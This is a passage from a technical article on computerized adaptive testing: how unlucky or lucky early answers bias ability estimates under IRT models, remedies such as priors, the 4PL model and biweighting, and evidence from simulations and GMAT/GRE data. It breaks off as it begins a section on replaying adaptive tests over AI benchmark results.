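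The imbalance grows during recovery. When the misleading answers arrive, the items roughly match the provisional estimate, so a correct answer adds 0.30 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.50. After a lucky start, the estimate falls until the early items are far above it. Each lucky answer's contribution then shrinks towards 0.12 or less, so the effect of the lucky start fades by itself. After an unlucky start, the estimate rises until the early items are far below it, and each mistake's contribution moves towards −0.95, which makes the mistakes harder to outweigh.

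Suppose a person with an ability of 0 gets five items right at difficulties of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. If the other 35 items are well matched and the answers to them are average, the final estimate is about 0.25 logits too high. If the person instead gets five items wrong at difficulties of 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2, the estimate is about 0.6 logits too low.

But the 3PL model gives the lucky start a probability of about one in 50 and the unlucky start about one in 3,800. The asymmetry becomes a practical problem only if able people make careless mistakes more often than the model predicts, which is why some researchers use the 4PL model.

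Guessing also slows recovery in both directions. With c = 0.25 and a = 1, the best possible item gives 0.155 units of information, compared with 0.25 without guessing, so the test needs about 1.6 times as many items to gain the same information.

The convergence proof is also harder under the 3PL model, because the sum of contributions can be zero at more than one ability. Chang and Ying replace the factor L/P with a constant that depends only on c, so that the modified equation has at most one solution. They prove that the resulting estimate converges if discrimination stays within limits and c stays below a limit under 1.

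Both methods work in an endless test, but in a short test, such as one with 20 items, the modified equation protects less against lucky early guesses. For c = 0.25 the constant is about 0.85, so the lucky answer to the item 3 logits too hard now adds 0.60 instead of 0.12. The slip on the easy item subtracts 0.82.

### What a prior does to early luck

A normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 adds the term −θ to the sum. This term pulls the estimate towards the mean and contributes one unit of information, as much as four well-matched Rasch items.

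Early swings are therefore much smaller, because the nth answer moves the estimate by about 2/(n + 4) logits instead of 2/n. Under the Rasch model, one correct answer at difficulty 0 raises the estimate to 0.40, and five in a row, each to an item at the current estimate, raise it to 1.54.

But the pull towards the mean continues after the luck has passed. With n well-matched items, the estimate is too close to the mean by roughly 4/(n + 4) of the person's distance from it. This error is zero for someone of average ability, but for someone with an ability of 3 it is about 0.5 logits after 20 items and 0.27 after 40.

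Whether a prior helps after a bad start depends on the direction of the luck. If an average person has a lucky run, the prior pulls the estimate back towards the truth. If a very able person makes early mistakes, the luck and the prior both push the estimate down, and later answers have to overcome both. If a very weak person guesses well at the start, both push the estimate up.

*Precision of Warm's Weighted Likelihood Estimates for a Polytomous Model*, a 2001 simulation study, shows that in adaptive tests whose items allow partial credit, two estimates based on a prior had larger bias but smaller standard errors than maximum likelihood. These estimates were the mean and the peak of the updated distribution of ability. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* uses the mean, with a standard normal prior, to score AI models on medical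 questions. The estimate for an AI model far from the average of that prior would fall short in the same way as a person's.

Another option is to damp early changes in the ability estimate. Tosun, Aybek and Sinan (2025), in *Stabilizing Maximum Likelihood Estimation with a Damping Factor in the Initial Phase*, added a damping factor to maximum likelihood estimation at the start of simulated 3PL tests. It reduced extreme swings and made the estimates more accurate, particularly in short tests. Since the damping applies only at the start, it should avoid the lasting influence of a prior.

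Yang, Wei and Chen (2024), in *On the Consistency of Bayesian Adaptive Testing under the Rasch Model*, state that the mean and median of the updated distribution converge to the true ability as the test gets longer, under any rule for choosing items and even if the prior is badly wrong. The result assumes that abilities and difficulties lie within fixed limits and that the prior gives positive density to every ability in the range. The peak of the distribution also converges if the prior has a suitable single-peaked shape, such as a normal curve cut off at both ends.

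Their proof has a gap. It starts with difficulties fixed in advance and then averages over all the sequences an adaptive test might produce. But in an adaptive test the difficulties give information about the answers, because a harder item usually follows a correct answer. Someone who knows the whole sequence of difficulties can no longer treat the answers as independent Rasch responses.

The conclusion still holds, because an argument like Chang and Ying's supplies the missing step. Given the history so far, the surprise on each new answer still averages zero, and the fixed limits guarantee a minimum of information from every item. Total information therefore keeps growing, while the prior's contribution stays the same.

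Yang and colleagues also simulated 30-item tests to compare a Bayesian procedure, which chose the items and scored the answers, with the usual maximum-information method. The Bayesian procedure was about as accurate after 10 items as the usual method was after 20. The usual method did better at extreme abilities, which is consistent with the shortfall calculation.

### When the bank has no suitable items

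The pull on the estimate is strongest when the computer can give items at the person's true level. How closely it can match that level depends on the size and spread of the item bank. The table shows the average information per item for a 40-item Rasch test that uses the items closest to that level, from a bank with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3.

| Items in the bank | Person with ability 0 | Person with ability 3 |
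|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The large bank comes close to the maximum of 0.25 for both people. The small bank gives the able person less than half that maximum, because the test soon runs out of hard items and has to use easier ones.

The problem is worse for someone whose ability is above the difficulty of the hardest item in the bank. A person with an ability of 5 would on average get only 1.3 of the 60 items wrong. One extra slip lowers the estimate by about 0.6 logits even if the person answers the whole bank, compared with 0.1 in a well-matched 40-item test. A bank can lack hard enough items when a test taker is much stronger than the people or AI models whose answers were used to calibrate it.

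Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give general conditions for convergence under the 2PL model and its extension to several abilities. The true ability must lie inside the range that the computer searches, and the items' discriminations and difficulties must stay within limits. The average information per item must stay above some positive minimum and approach a fixed value. Under these conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate converges for any selection rule, even if the test uses each item only once.

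A gap in the bank does not by itself violate these conditions. Items 2 logits too easy still give 0.105 units of information each, so an endless supply of them would eventually correct any bad start. Lee and Li let the bank grow with the length of the test, but a real bank has a finite number of items and can give only a finite amount of information.

Lee and Li also simulated tests that measure two abilities to see how soon the choice of items settles. In one test with a bank of 200 different items, the mix of difficulties and discriminations after 30 items was already close to the mix after 100. This suggests the start need not affect item selection for long, but Lee and Li did not separately examine people with misleading early answers in the simulation.

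All these theorems treat the item parameters as known, but in practice they are estimated with error. According to *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, random errors in these estimates make the reported standard error too small, which can stop a variable-length test too soon. A person with an unlucky start then has fewer items on which to recover.

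## Simulated examinees who start with mistakes or lucky guesses

Nobody knows a real examinee's true ability, so nobody can say exactly how wrong the score is. In a simulation, a researcher sets the true ability, say 3 logits, and a computer answers each item at random with the chance of success that the model gives for that ability. To imitate early mistakes or lucky guesses, the researcher marks the first few answers wrong or right regardless of ability, then lets the rest of the test run normally. The error is the final estimate minus the true ability, and the bias is the average error over many simulated tests.

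Forced answers are harder to recover from than a badly chosen first item, because a badly chosen item doesn't put misleading answers in the record. A 2015 essay on Rasch measurement describes simulated tests that began one logit off target and took 5 or 6 items on average to get on target.

### Two early mistakes

Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, set the first two answers of some simulated examinees to both wrong or both right and let others answer normally. Able examinees' early mistakes led to considerable underestimates of their ability, even in 45-item tests. Lucky guesses by weak examinees caused much less bias, because under the 3PL model a slip on an easy item lowers the ability estimate more than a lucky answer to a hard item raises it.

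After early mistakes, the ability estimate drops and then climbs until the test ends. If it is still climbing at the last item, the examinee's true ability may well be higher than the final score.

A rough calculation can estimate the size of the effect for a hypothetical 45-item test of 3PL items with a = 1 and c = 0.25. The prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is the most probable ability. The early forced answers are to an item of difficulty 0 and then to an item one logit easier (after a mistake) or harder (after a lucky guess). All the other items match the examinee's ability, and the examinee answers them correctly at the expected rate.

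| True ability | Forced answers | Error in the final estimate (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | −0.39 |
| 3 | First two wrong | −0.72 |
| 3 | Last two wrong, on well-matched items | −0.55 |
| −3 | None | +0.37 |
| −3 | First two right | +0.42 |

Even when no answers are forced, the prior leaves both examinees' ability estimates almost 0.4 logits too close to the mean. The early mistakes add 0.33 logits to the able examinee's error, while the lucky guesses add only 0.05 logits to the weak examinee's.

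Two mistakes at the end of the test, on well-matched items, still add 0.16 logits. Early mistakes do about twice as much damage because they fall on items that are far too easy for this examinee. An experiment that forces only the first answers cannot separate the effect of the answers themselves from the effect of their timing. It would have to force the same answers at other points too, as GMAC's *Guess Again* (2011) did with strings of correct answers on the GMAT, a business school entrance exam.

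The table also assumes that all items discriminate equally. If the first two items have a discrimination of 2, as they might when the computer picks the most informative items first, the able examinee's estimate ends up about 1.2 logits too low instead of 0.72.

In *The Effect of Aberrant Responses on Ability Estimation in Computer Adaptive Tests*, Gören, Kara and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with shorter tests. They simulated 2,600 examinees, 200 at each of 13 abilities from −3 to 3, and gave each 30 items from a bank of 300. Every test started from an ability of 0, and items were chosen at random from the five most informative. With 3PL scoring, the bias was −0.01 logits with no forced answers, −0.11 when the first answer was forced to be wrong, and −0.13 when the first two were.

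Those averages cover all 13 ability levels, so they understate the harm to able examinees, who bore most of it. Most of the weakest examinees would have got an item of medium difficulty wrong anyway, so forcing the mistake changed little for them.

### Failing on purpose

An old cheating strategy shows how much harm unsuitable items do by themselves. Some adaptive tests let examinees change their answers at the end, so a candidate could answer every item wrong on purpose, get a very easy test and then correct every answer.

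In 1995, Gershon and Bergstrom worked through the extreme case, in which a candidate deliberately fails all 30 items on a test and then goes back to correct the answers. According to *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, low-ability candidates gain at most 0.2 logits this way, and able candidates always lose. Candidates who leave without making the corrections can lose 8 logits or more.

Able candidates score too low because the items are too easy to measure their ability. Suppose the 30 items have an average difficulty of −3 and the tester counts a perfect record as 29.5 out of 30 to get a finite score. By Wright's formula, the score is −3 + ln(29.5/0.5), or about 1.1 logits, even if the candidate's true ability is 4. One slip lowers it to about 0.4. An ordinary adaptive test would give the candidate more items after a slip and a chance to recover, but here the test is already over.

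The strategy therefore fails even though the final record contains no deliberate mistakes. A run of easy items is enough to make an able person's score too low and very sensitive to a single slip.

Honest reviewing has little effect on ability estimates. In *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright let 220 students change their answers at the end of an adaptive test, and the estimates from before and after the review correlated at 0.98.

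### Items known in advance

Some examinees have seen items before the test, for example because earlier candidates shared them. Their advantage can continue well past the opening items, so they may never give a long run of normal answers that would bring their ability estimate down.

Kara, Doğan and Erdem Kara (2024), in *Robustness of Computer Adaptive Tests to the Presence of Item Preknowledge*, simulated 1,000 examinees taking a 30-item test. They leaked 10%, 20% or 30% of the items, chosen from those the computer used most often. They gave 10% or 20% of the examinees, all of below-average ability, a 90% chance of answering a leaked item correctly.

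The table shows the worst case, in which 20% of examinees knew 30% of the items. The errors are root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. Kara and colleagues report the error for the whole group. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how large the error must have been among those who knew the items if everyone else's error stayed the same.

| Model and scoring | No leak, everyone | Leak, everyone | Leak, those who knew items |
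|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL, maximum likelihood | 0.30 | 0.53 | about 1.0 |
| 2PL, with a prior | 0.28 | 0.48 | about 0.9 |
| 3PL, maximum likelihood | 0.36 | 0.52 | about 0.9 |
| 3PL, with a prior | 0.33 | 0.44 | about 0.7 |

Two lucky guesses would leave an error far smaller than around one logit after 30 items. The 3PL model somewhat reduces the effect of lucky guesses because it accounts for the possibility that a weak examinee who answers a hard item correctly may have guessed. But the 2PL model had the smaller error in most of the milder cases.

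The item selection rule also matters. Kara and colleagues cite a 2008 simulation in which organised item theft did more damage under the usual maximum-information rule, which overuses the most discriminating items, than under Chang and Ying's a-stratified design.

However, a 2009 simulation, which Kara and colleagues also cite, found that adaptive tests resisted small-scale cheating better than conventional tests did.

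### Allowing for careless errors

The 3PL model assumes that a sufficiently able person practically never gets an easy item wrong. In 1981 Barton and Lord proposed the 4PL model, which drops this assumption:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The new parameter, d, is the highest chance anyone can have of answering the item correctly. Rulison and Loken set it to 0.98, so even the most able examinee gets the item wrong 2% of the time.

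Even a 2% allowance changes how the scoring treats a mistake on a very easy item. The table shows what a wrong answer contributes to the sum that determines the estimate, with a = 1 and c = 0.25.

| How far the item is below the person's ability (logits) | Wrong answer, 3PL | Wrong answer, 4PL with d = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.47 |
| 1 | −0.73 | −0.66 |
| 2 | −0.88 | −0.72 |
| 3 | −0.95 | −0.60 |
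| 4 | −0.98 | −0.39 |
| 5 | −0.99 | −0.20 |

Under the 3PL model, the penalty keeps growing towards −1 as the item gets easier, but under the 4PL model it is largest when the item is about 2 logits below the examinee's estimated ability. Beyond that it fades, because carelessness becomes a better explanation of the mistake than low ability. So as an able examinee's estimate rises further above the difficulty of the early items, the early mistakes count for less and the estimate can rise faster.

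Rulison and Loken found that combining the 4PL model with a weaker prior reduced bias and overall error for able examinees who started badly. This combination also did slightly better than using the less discriminating items first.

The 4PL model helps more when the early items are highly discriminating. In the 45-item example, it reduces the able examinee's error only from 0.72 to 0.65 logits, but if the two early items have a discrimination of 2, it reduces the error from 1.2 to about 0.5. A very able person is very unlikely to fail a highly discriminating easy item through lack of ability, so under the 4PL model the mistake is almost certainly due to carelessness.

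Later simulations disagree about the benefit. Liao, Ho and colleagues (2012), in *The four-parameter logistic item response theory model as a robust method*, concluded that the 4PL model was more robust than the 3PL and also more efficient, meaning that tests needed fewer items to reach their stopping rule. Gören and colleagues also recommend it, but their own figures for the 30-item test give little support:

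| Forced answers | Root mean square error, 3PL | Root mean square error, 4PL | Bias, 3PL | Bias, 4PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.358 | 0.369 | −0.007 | −0.010 |
| First wrong | 0.419 | 0.419 | −0.110 | −0.086 |
| First two wrong | 0.435 | 0.445 | −0.132 | −0.128 |

The 4PL model reduced the bias a little when the first answer was wrong, mostly for able examinees. It hardly helped after two mistakes, although Rulison and Loken saw an improvement in that case.

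In tests that ran until the standard error fell below 0.30, the 4PL model had a clear advantage in one case, but this is weak evidence that it is better. When the first answer was wrong, its error was 0.375, compared with 0.412 for the 3PL model. However, the 3PL error was only 0.378 when the first two answers were wrong. A second mistake should not make scores more accurate, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation with 26,000 simulated tests per condition, so something else probably differed between those runs.

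Gören and colleagues also generated a separate item bank, and apparently separate answers, for each model. If the answers were separate, the examinees in the 4PL tests made careless mistakes throughout, while those in the 3PL tests made only the forced ones. A better comparison would score the same answers under both models.

For people with no early mistakes, the 4PL model is only slightly less precise than the 3PL. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, the best possible item gives 0.144 units of information under the 4PL and 0.155 under the 3PL, which raises the standard error by about 4%. The 30-item tests with no forced answers show a similar difference, 0.369 under the 4PL against 0.358 under the 3PL. The 4PL estimate is also about 0.06 logits too high for someone who never makes careless mistakes, because the model assumes a small chance of them. Since this affects all careful examinees about equally,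 it hardly changes how they compare.

### A weaker prior

Rulison and Loken also made the prior less informative. In the 45-item example, raising the prior's variance from 1 to 4 cuts its pull towards the mean to a quarter. The table shows how far the estimate falls short for the examinee with an ability of 3.

| Scoring | No forced answers | First two wrong | Added by the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
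| 3PL, prior variance 1 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 4PL, prior variance 1 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 3PL, prior variance 4 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 4PL, prior variance 4 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The weaker prior reduces total error more than the 4PL model does, but nearly all of that reduction comes from the prior pulling less on the ability estimate. The early mistakes still add about 0.3 logits of error under the 3PL model, so a weaker prior does little to offset them.

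This makes everyone else's scores noisier. In Kara and colleagues' simulation, removing the prior altogether raised the typical error on tests without leaked items from 0.28 to 0.30 logits under the 2PL model and from 0.33 to 0.36 under the 3PL. To make up for the difference, a tester would need roughly 15% more items under the 2PL and 22% more under the 3PL.

That is close to the most accuracy a tester would lose by dropping the prior, because the simulated abilities came from a standard normal distribution, where such a prior works best. Weakening the prior loses less accuracy than dropping it. If the test takers differ a lot from the people the tester had in mind, dropping the prior may even make the scores more accurate.

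### Less weight for unsuitable items

Some statisticians leave the model alone and give less weight to answers on items far from the person's level. Mislevy and Bock's biweight method, from 1982, multiplies each answer's contribution by

w = (1 − (r/4)²)², where r = a × (θ − b)

and ignores the answer completely if r is above 4 or below −4. With a discrimination of 1, an item one logit away keeps 88% of its weight, an item two logits away keeps 56%, and an item three logits away keeps only 19%.

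In *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, Jian, Dai and Deng (2021) compare several methods on a fixed ten-item test with difficulties from −4 to 4. One imaginary person gets the five easiest items right and the rest wrong. Two others have the same record, except that each makes one extra mistake. The 3PL and 4PL estimates assume c = 0.2, and the 4PL also assumes d = 0.95.

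| Answers | 2PL | 3PL | 4PL | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easiest right | 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Also misses the item at −4 | −0.76 | −1.64 | −0.19 | 0.05 |
| Also misses the item at −2 | −0.76 | −1.44 | −1.82 | −0.62 |

The biweight method ignores the mistake on the easiest item and leaves the ordinary record almost unchanged. The 4PL model also largely discounts that mistake. But it gives the person who misses the item at −2 an even lower estimate than the 3PL does, because that item is not easy enough for carelessness to be the obvious explanation. Ten answers also provide very little evidence. Under the 4PL model, this person's record is almost as likely at an ability of −1.0 as at −1.8, so a small change in the assumptions can change the estimate a lot.

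Jian and colleagues propose a compromise that allows for guessing only on items much too hard for the person, and for slips only where carelessness appears. It gives 0.07 for the ordinary record and 0.06 for the person who misses the easiest item. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty in practice is deciding which mistakes were careless.

In 2026, Gao and colleagues designed weighted maximum a posteriori (WMAP), a method for adaptive tests that combines a prior with weights that favour answers to items near the examinee's level. In their simulations, WMAP made the estimates substantially more accurate for examinees with guesses or slips, and it also improved them for examinees who answered normally.

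Reweighting shouldn't help normal examinees in a long test that fits the model, so any gain probably comes from short tests or from the opening items, where Gao and colleagues expect the weights to be most useful. They also report good results on real data, though the true abilities of those examinees are unknown.

Weighting by distance works only after a delay. Just after two early mistakes, the estimate is low and the missed items seem to suit the examinee, so they keep nearly all their weight. They lose weight only once later answers have raised the estimate. The 4PL model has the same delay. Both methods can speed up the recovery, but neither can do much to stop the computer from choosing several items that are too easy.

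The weights can also discard useful evidence if the bank has few items at the person's level. Suppose half the items match the person's level and the other half are two logits too easy or too hard, all with a discrimination of 1. The biweight method then loses about 5% of the available information. The loss is smaller if the bank has plenty of items at the person's level.

### How often such starts happen

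Simulations with forced answers show how much a bad start affects the result, but not how many people have one. The 3PL model can be used to estimate that proportion. The table uses the same early items as the 45-item example.

| True ability | Start | Chance under the 3PL model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | First two wrong | about 1 in 2,100 |
| 2 | First two wrong | about 1 in 310 |
| −2 | First two right | about 1 in 10 |
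| −3 | First two right | about 1 in 13 |

Here too, the harmful start is rare. In 2011, Bert Green objected to Rulison and Loken's conclusion on similar grounds. According to Jian and colleagues, he argued that very proficient people rarely miss items of medium difficulty, and that the supposed bias comes from analysing the data selectively.

Examinees who have unlucky starts get scores that are too low on average, even on a test whose scores are right on average across all examinees. But other people's good luck doesn't help someone who fails an exam after a bad start.

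The objection also relies on the 3PL model's figure for how often able people slip. If nerves or an unfamiliar screen add a 10% chance of a careless mistake on each of the first two items, the chance that the person with an ability of 3 misses both rises from 1 in 2,100 to about 1 in 70. Researchers cannot use a simulation to find out which figure is closer to the truth, because they choose the rate of slips themselves.

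The few estimates from actual answers vary widely. Barton and Lord rescored thousands of students on four exams with d set to 0.99 and then 0.98, and found the changes too small to matter in practice, as one would expect if few students make careless mistakes on very easy items. But Gören and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Loken and Rulison, based on real and simulated data, that estimated d at 0.72 to 0.89. At those values, even the most able people would answer wrongly 11% to 28% of the time.

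## What data from real examinees show

### The dispute over the first questions

Many people who take the GMAT believe that the first ten questions largely decide their score. *GMAT Adaptive Testing Explained*, a guide from the test-preparation site Test Ninjas, calls this one of the most persistent myths about the exam. Test-takers who act on this belief spend longer on the early questions and have less time for the late ones.

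The argument behind it is reasonable. The first few answers move the provisional estimate much further than later ones do, and the estimate determines which items come next. Beat The GMAT's *Part 2 of 3 CAT FAQ Intermediate* (2010) offers a milder version. It advises examinees to give every question full attention, but adds that missing a couple of very hard questions late in the test usually does less damage.

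That is plausible for a multiple-choice test, though mainly because the questions are hard rather than because they come late. Under the 3PL model with a = 1 and c = 0.25, a wrong answer instead of a right one changes the sum that determines the estimate by 0.60 if the item is one logit too hard and by 0.92 if it is one logit too easy. Under the Rasch model, the change is 1 in both cases. An able examinee meets most of the easy items at the start, so the effects of difficulty and timing are easy to confuse.

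The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the GMAT, rejects the belief. Guo (2016), GMAC's head of psychometrics, says in a set of slides titled *GMAT Psychometrics* that all questions count and that adaptive testing is "self correcting". The slides describe likelihood scoring, which ignores the order of the answers and so gives the first ten no extra weight. But this does not address the other half of the argument, that early answers change which items a person gets.

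Unlike Guo, Kimura (2017) says in *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives* that the test does not correct itself if nerves make someone miss the first few items. Each is partly right. The difficulty of the items does return towards the person's level, but the early wrong answers still count.

Guo's argument about time is stronger. By his account, someone who answers two thirds of the questions, all correctly, and leaves the rest blank can get at most two thirds of the perfect score. A slow, careful start can therefore lower the score more than it raises it. The effect of leaving only a few questions blank is less clear. *Guess What?* (Talento-Miller and Guo, 2009) studied guesses and omissions at the end of real tests, separately for the verbal and quantitative sections. According to GMAC's advice page *GMAT Guessing*, with five or fewer verbal questions left,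 it makes no difference whether the examinee guesses or skips them, but in the shorter quantitative section guessing is usually better.

A scoring rule on the adaptive GRE, a graduate admissions test from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), made the strategy more tempting. According to *Computing Scores for Incomplete GRE General Computer Adaptive Tests*, examinees could get a score after answering 80% of the items, provided they stayed until time ran out. ETS wanted to avoid penalising examinees who worked slowly, but the rule also let people spend more time on the early items and skip the last fifth.

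Time pressure can also produce bad luck at the end of a test. *Effects of Differentially Time-Consuming Tests on Computer-Adaptive Test Scores* cites research on a non-adaptive computer version of one GRE section, in which many students had to guess at random to finish. On an adaptive test, a lucky start brings harder items, and if those take longer, the examinee could have to rush at the end. The usual models of recovery leave out this effect.

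### Correct answers inserted into real records

In its 2011 study, GMAC used data from real examinees to simulate the effect of strings of correct answers at different positions in the exam. The experiment is partly artificial because, once an early answer changes, the computer may choose items that the examinee never saw, and nobody can know how that person would have answered them. But it lets researchers see how a string changes the score without knowing the person's true ability.

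GMAC concluded that the results refuted the belief that the first items matter most. Position still mattered, but its effect depended on the length of the string, the section of the exam and the examinee's ability. GMAC also warned that the results might not apply to other exams, because this one has its own restrictions on which items the computer may choose.

The 3PL model predicts something similar for lucky answers. In the 45-item example, two lucky guesses add 0.05 logits to the error for an examinee with an ability of −3 if they come at the start, and 0.08 if they come at the end on well-matched items. For an average examinee on a 40-item test without a prior, five correct answers in a row raise the final estimate by about a quarter of a logit, whether they come at the start or the end.

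In the same example, however, early mistakes lower an able examinee's score about twice as much as late ones. GMAC left the study of wrong answers for future research. Its result is therefore good evidence against the general belief about the first ten questions, but not much evidence about the case that worried Rulison and Loken, an able person who starts badly.

GMAC has also since introduced a new edition of the exam, in 2023, with a redesigned adaptive method. According to ETS's *General Test Enhancement FAQs for Score Users*, the exam still adapts after every question, with a plan to let examinees change up to three answers per section.

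### A scoring failure with another cause

Chang and Ying set out to explain reports of unexpectedly low scores on adaptive tests. The GMAT had a serious scoring failure in this period, but the published accounts do not connect it with bad starts.

According to FairTest's *ETS Loses GMAT Contract*, nearly 1,000 people who took the GMAT in February and March 2000 received scores that were too low because of a grading error. ETS, which then ran the exam, took ten months to admit it. FairTest campaigns against standardised tests, so it is not a neutral source. Diverse, a higher education news outlet, repeated FairTest's account and added that the students learned of the error only after business schools had rejected many of them.

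A grading error can lower a score just as easily after a good start as after a bad one. This episode is therefore a reason to check the scoring software, but it isn't evidence that adaptive tests fail to recover from early mistakes.

A single early answer now matters less on the GRE. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* explains that the computer adapts by section instead of by question, and that scores are based on the number of correct answers. A lucky first answer no longer makes the second question harder, but it still counts, along with all the other answers in the first section, toward getting a harder second section.

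### Students who changed their answers

When someone corrects an early slip after an adaptive test, the correction changes the recorded answer but not the items that the slip led to. An experiment with answer changes can therefore help separate the distortion caused by a misleading early answer from the distortion caused by the unsuitable items that follow.

Lunz and colleagues randomly assigned medical technology students to two versions of an adaptive practice exam. The 220 students in one group could change their answers at the end, while the 492 in the other could not. The items came from a bank of 726 calibrated with the Rasch model. The test had at least 50 items and stopped once the estimate was 1.3 standard errors above or below the pass mark.

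Among the students who could change their answers, the ability estimates before and after review correlated at 0.98, and the average efficiency of the test fell by 1%. Efficiency compares the squared standard error before and after the changes. The average loss of information was 0.11 units, which is what half a well-matched item would provide. Four students would have needed 6 to 14 extra items to make up for their loss.

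These results are reassuring about ordinary corrections, but they are a weak test of recovery from a bad start. Students changed an average of 2 answers out of 96, and 85 students changed none, so the two estimates were bound to be similar. The changes were also usually scattered through the test instead of clustered at the beginning. The largest shift in an estimate was from 1.00 to 1.73 logits, for a student who changed 14 answers, 10 of them from wrong to right.

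Three students moved from fail to pass, each by correcting one answer. Their estimates were so close to the pass mark that neither the fail nor the pass was very certain.

The students who could change answers scored 0.08 logits higher on average than the others, and they were already about 0.06 logits ahead before making any changes. Lunz and colleagues suggest that knowing they could correct mistakes made these students more confident. But a gap that small between groups of this size could easily be chance. The exam also had no consequences for the students, who might have reviewed their answers differently in a real one.

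The experiment gives a rough idea of how often people notice careless mistakes. Students changed about 2% of their answers, and some of those changes were from right to wrong, so they corrected mistakes in less than 2%. That is close to the 2% allowance in Rulison and Loken's 4PL model and far below the 11% to 28% implied by Loken and Rulison's later estimates. However, students don't notice every careless mistake, and nervous mistakes may be concentrated at the start of the test.

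Corrections seem to help more often than they hurt. Of the 135 students who changed at least one answer, 71 raised their estimate and 30 lowered it. Education Week (2013) describes a larger ETS study of 8,000 GRE takers, in which 72% of those who changed quantitative answers and 77% of those who changed verbal answers improved their scores. So at least some wrong answers come from carelessness rather than low ability, and examinees can't correct them on a test that forbids changes.

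Kimura's own experiments provide separate evidence about unsuitable items. Five groups took tests from the same bank, some with items chosen for an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. One test had 16 items at 50%, and another had 25 items at 80%. A third had 19 items and used the easier target only for the first eight. Under the Rasch model, each test should collect about 4 units of information, for a standard error of 0.5 logits:

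| Test | Expected information |
|---|---|
| 16 items at 50% | 16 × 0.25 = 4.0 |
| 25 items at 80% | 25 × 0.16 = 4.0 |
| 8 items at 80%, then 11 at 50% | 8 × 0.16 + 11 × 0.25 = 4.0 |

The groups' average estimates were almost identical, and the standard errors were as low as expected or lower. Easy items at the start therefore did not noticeably lower the average score, and three extra items were enough to make up for the lost precision. But the computer chose these easy items on purpose, whereas after an unlucky start the test has both easy items and misleading answers.

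### Do the predicted gains appear in real exams?

Calculations of how quickly a test recovers depend on how much information each answer gives, which is computed from the IRT model. If the model is slightly wrong, the test may collect less information than the computer reports and recover more slowly than calculated.

In *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, Benton (2021) compared the model's figures with results from 159 real school exams, mostly GCSEs and A levels in England. At least 5,000 students had taken each exam. Benton cut every exam to half its length in several ways. Some gave all students the same half, while others imitated an adaptive test by using each student's stored answers to choose the next item.

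The two measures of quality were reliability and predictive value. Reliability, as calculated by the IRT model, is the estimated share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between students. Predictive value is the correlation between students' scores and their results in all their other exams that session.

The table shows both measures as equivalent test lengths. A figure of 70% means that the shortened exam did as well as a random selection of 70% of the original items. The methods that use discrimination also give more weight to discriminating items when choosing them.

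| How the half was chosen | Equivalent length by IRT reliability | Equivalent length by predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51% | 50% |
| Same items for everyone, by difficulty | 59% | 60% |
| Adaptive, by difficulty | 65% | 62% |
| Same items for everyone, by difficulty and discrimination | 71% | 66% |
| Adaptive, by difficulty and discrimination | 81% | 69% |

Adapting the more sophisticated test to each student produced a gain equivalent to 10 percentage points of test length by the model's own measure, but only 3 in the comparison with other exams. This discrepancy is small in absolute terms, since the best adaptive version had a correlation of 0.785 with the other exams and its reliability implied about 0.794. The best fixed half had a correlation of 0.782.

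When Benton repeated the analysis with simulated answers that fitted the model exactly, most of the discrepancy disappeared, so the cause must be some difference between the model and real students. The usual checks would not have revealed that difference, since 152 of the 159 exams met the recommended limit on one standard measure of fit.

One common explanation is that adaptive tests tend to choose items whose discrimination was overestimated during calibration, but large samples make that less likely here. Benton suggests instead that choosing different items may slightly change what the exam measures. For example, a history exam that favours the most discriminating questions might give less attention to some topics. If so, early luck could affect the content of a student's test as well as its difficulty.

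Benton did not separate students who started badly from the rest, so the analysis cannot show how much slower their recovery was. It may also understate the benefits of adaptive testing. The exams had a median of 32 items, and the simulated adaptive test could use only half of them, while a real adaptive test would choose from a large bank. The students had also answered everything on paper, so a hard or easy sequence of items could not have affected their nerves or pace.

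### Working without the true ability

*Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) presents adaptive versions of two tests of how well people understand charts. In one part of the project, participants took both the adaptive and the original versions, so the researchers could compare the standard errors of the two. But they used simulations to measure recovery from a wrong answer, because their definition of recovery required knowing the test taker's true ability.

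They concluded that people recover quickly, but their definition of recovery is lenient. A person counts as recovered once the estimate is no further from the truth than it was just after the mistake. If a wrong answer increases the error from 0.3 to 0.8 logits and the next answer reduces it to 0.79, the person has recovered by this definition. A stricter definition would require the error to return to 0.3.

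With real examinees, even the direction of the error is uncertain. Someone who misses the first three items and then does well may be an able person who was unlucky or nervous at the start, or a weaker person who was lucky later. A better result on another exam supports the first explanation, but that exam has its own errors and may measure something slightly different.

A large testing programme could get closer to an answer by using a second, independent test to identify very able examinees. It could then compare the first-test scores of those who missed the opening two items with the scores of those who missed two in a row later. The 3PL model predicts that only one in 2,100 examinees with an ability of 3 will miss the opening two. At that rate, finding 50 of them would take about 105,000 examinees of that ability. If nerves raise the rate to one in 70, about 3,500 would be enough.

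## Adaptive selection replayed on stored answers from AI models

An AI model can take a test of 5,000 items, which is too long for any person. Developers routinely run their models on whole benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an answer key, and public leaderboards store the result for every item. Researchers can therefore simulate an adaptive test from the stored results without asking the model anything new. Benton did something similar with much shorter school exams.

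### How a replay works

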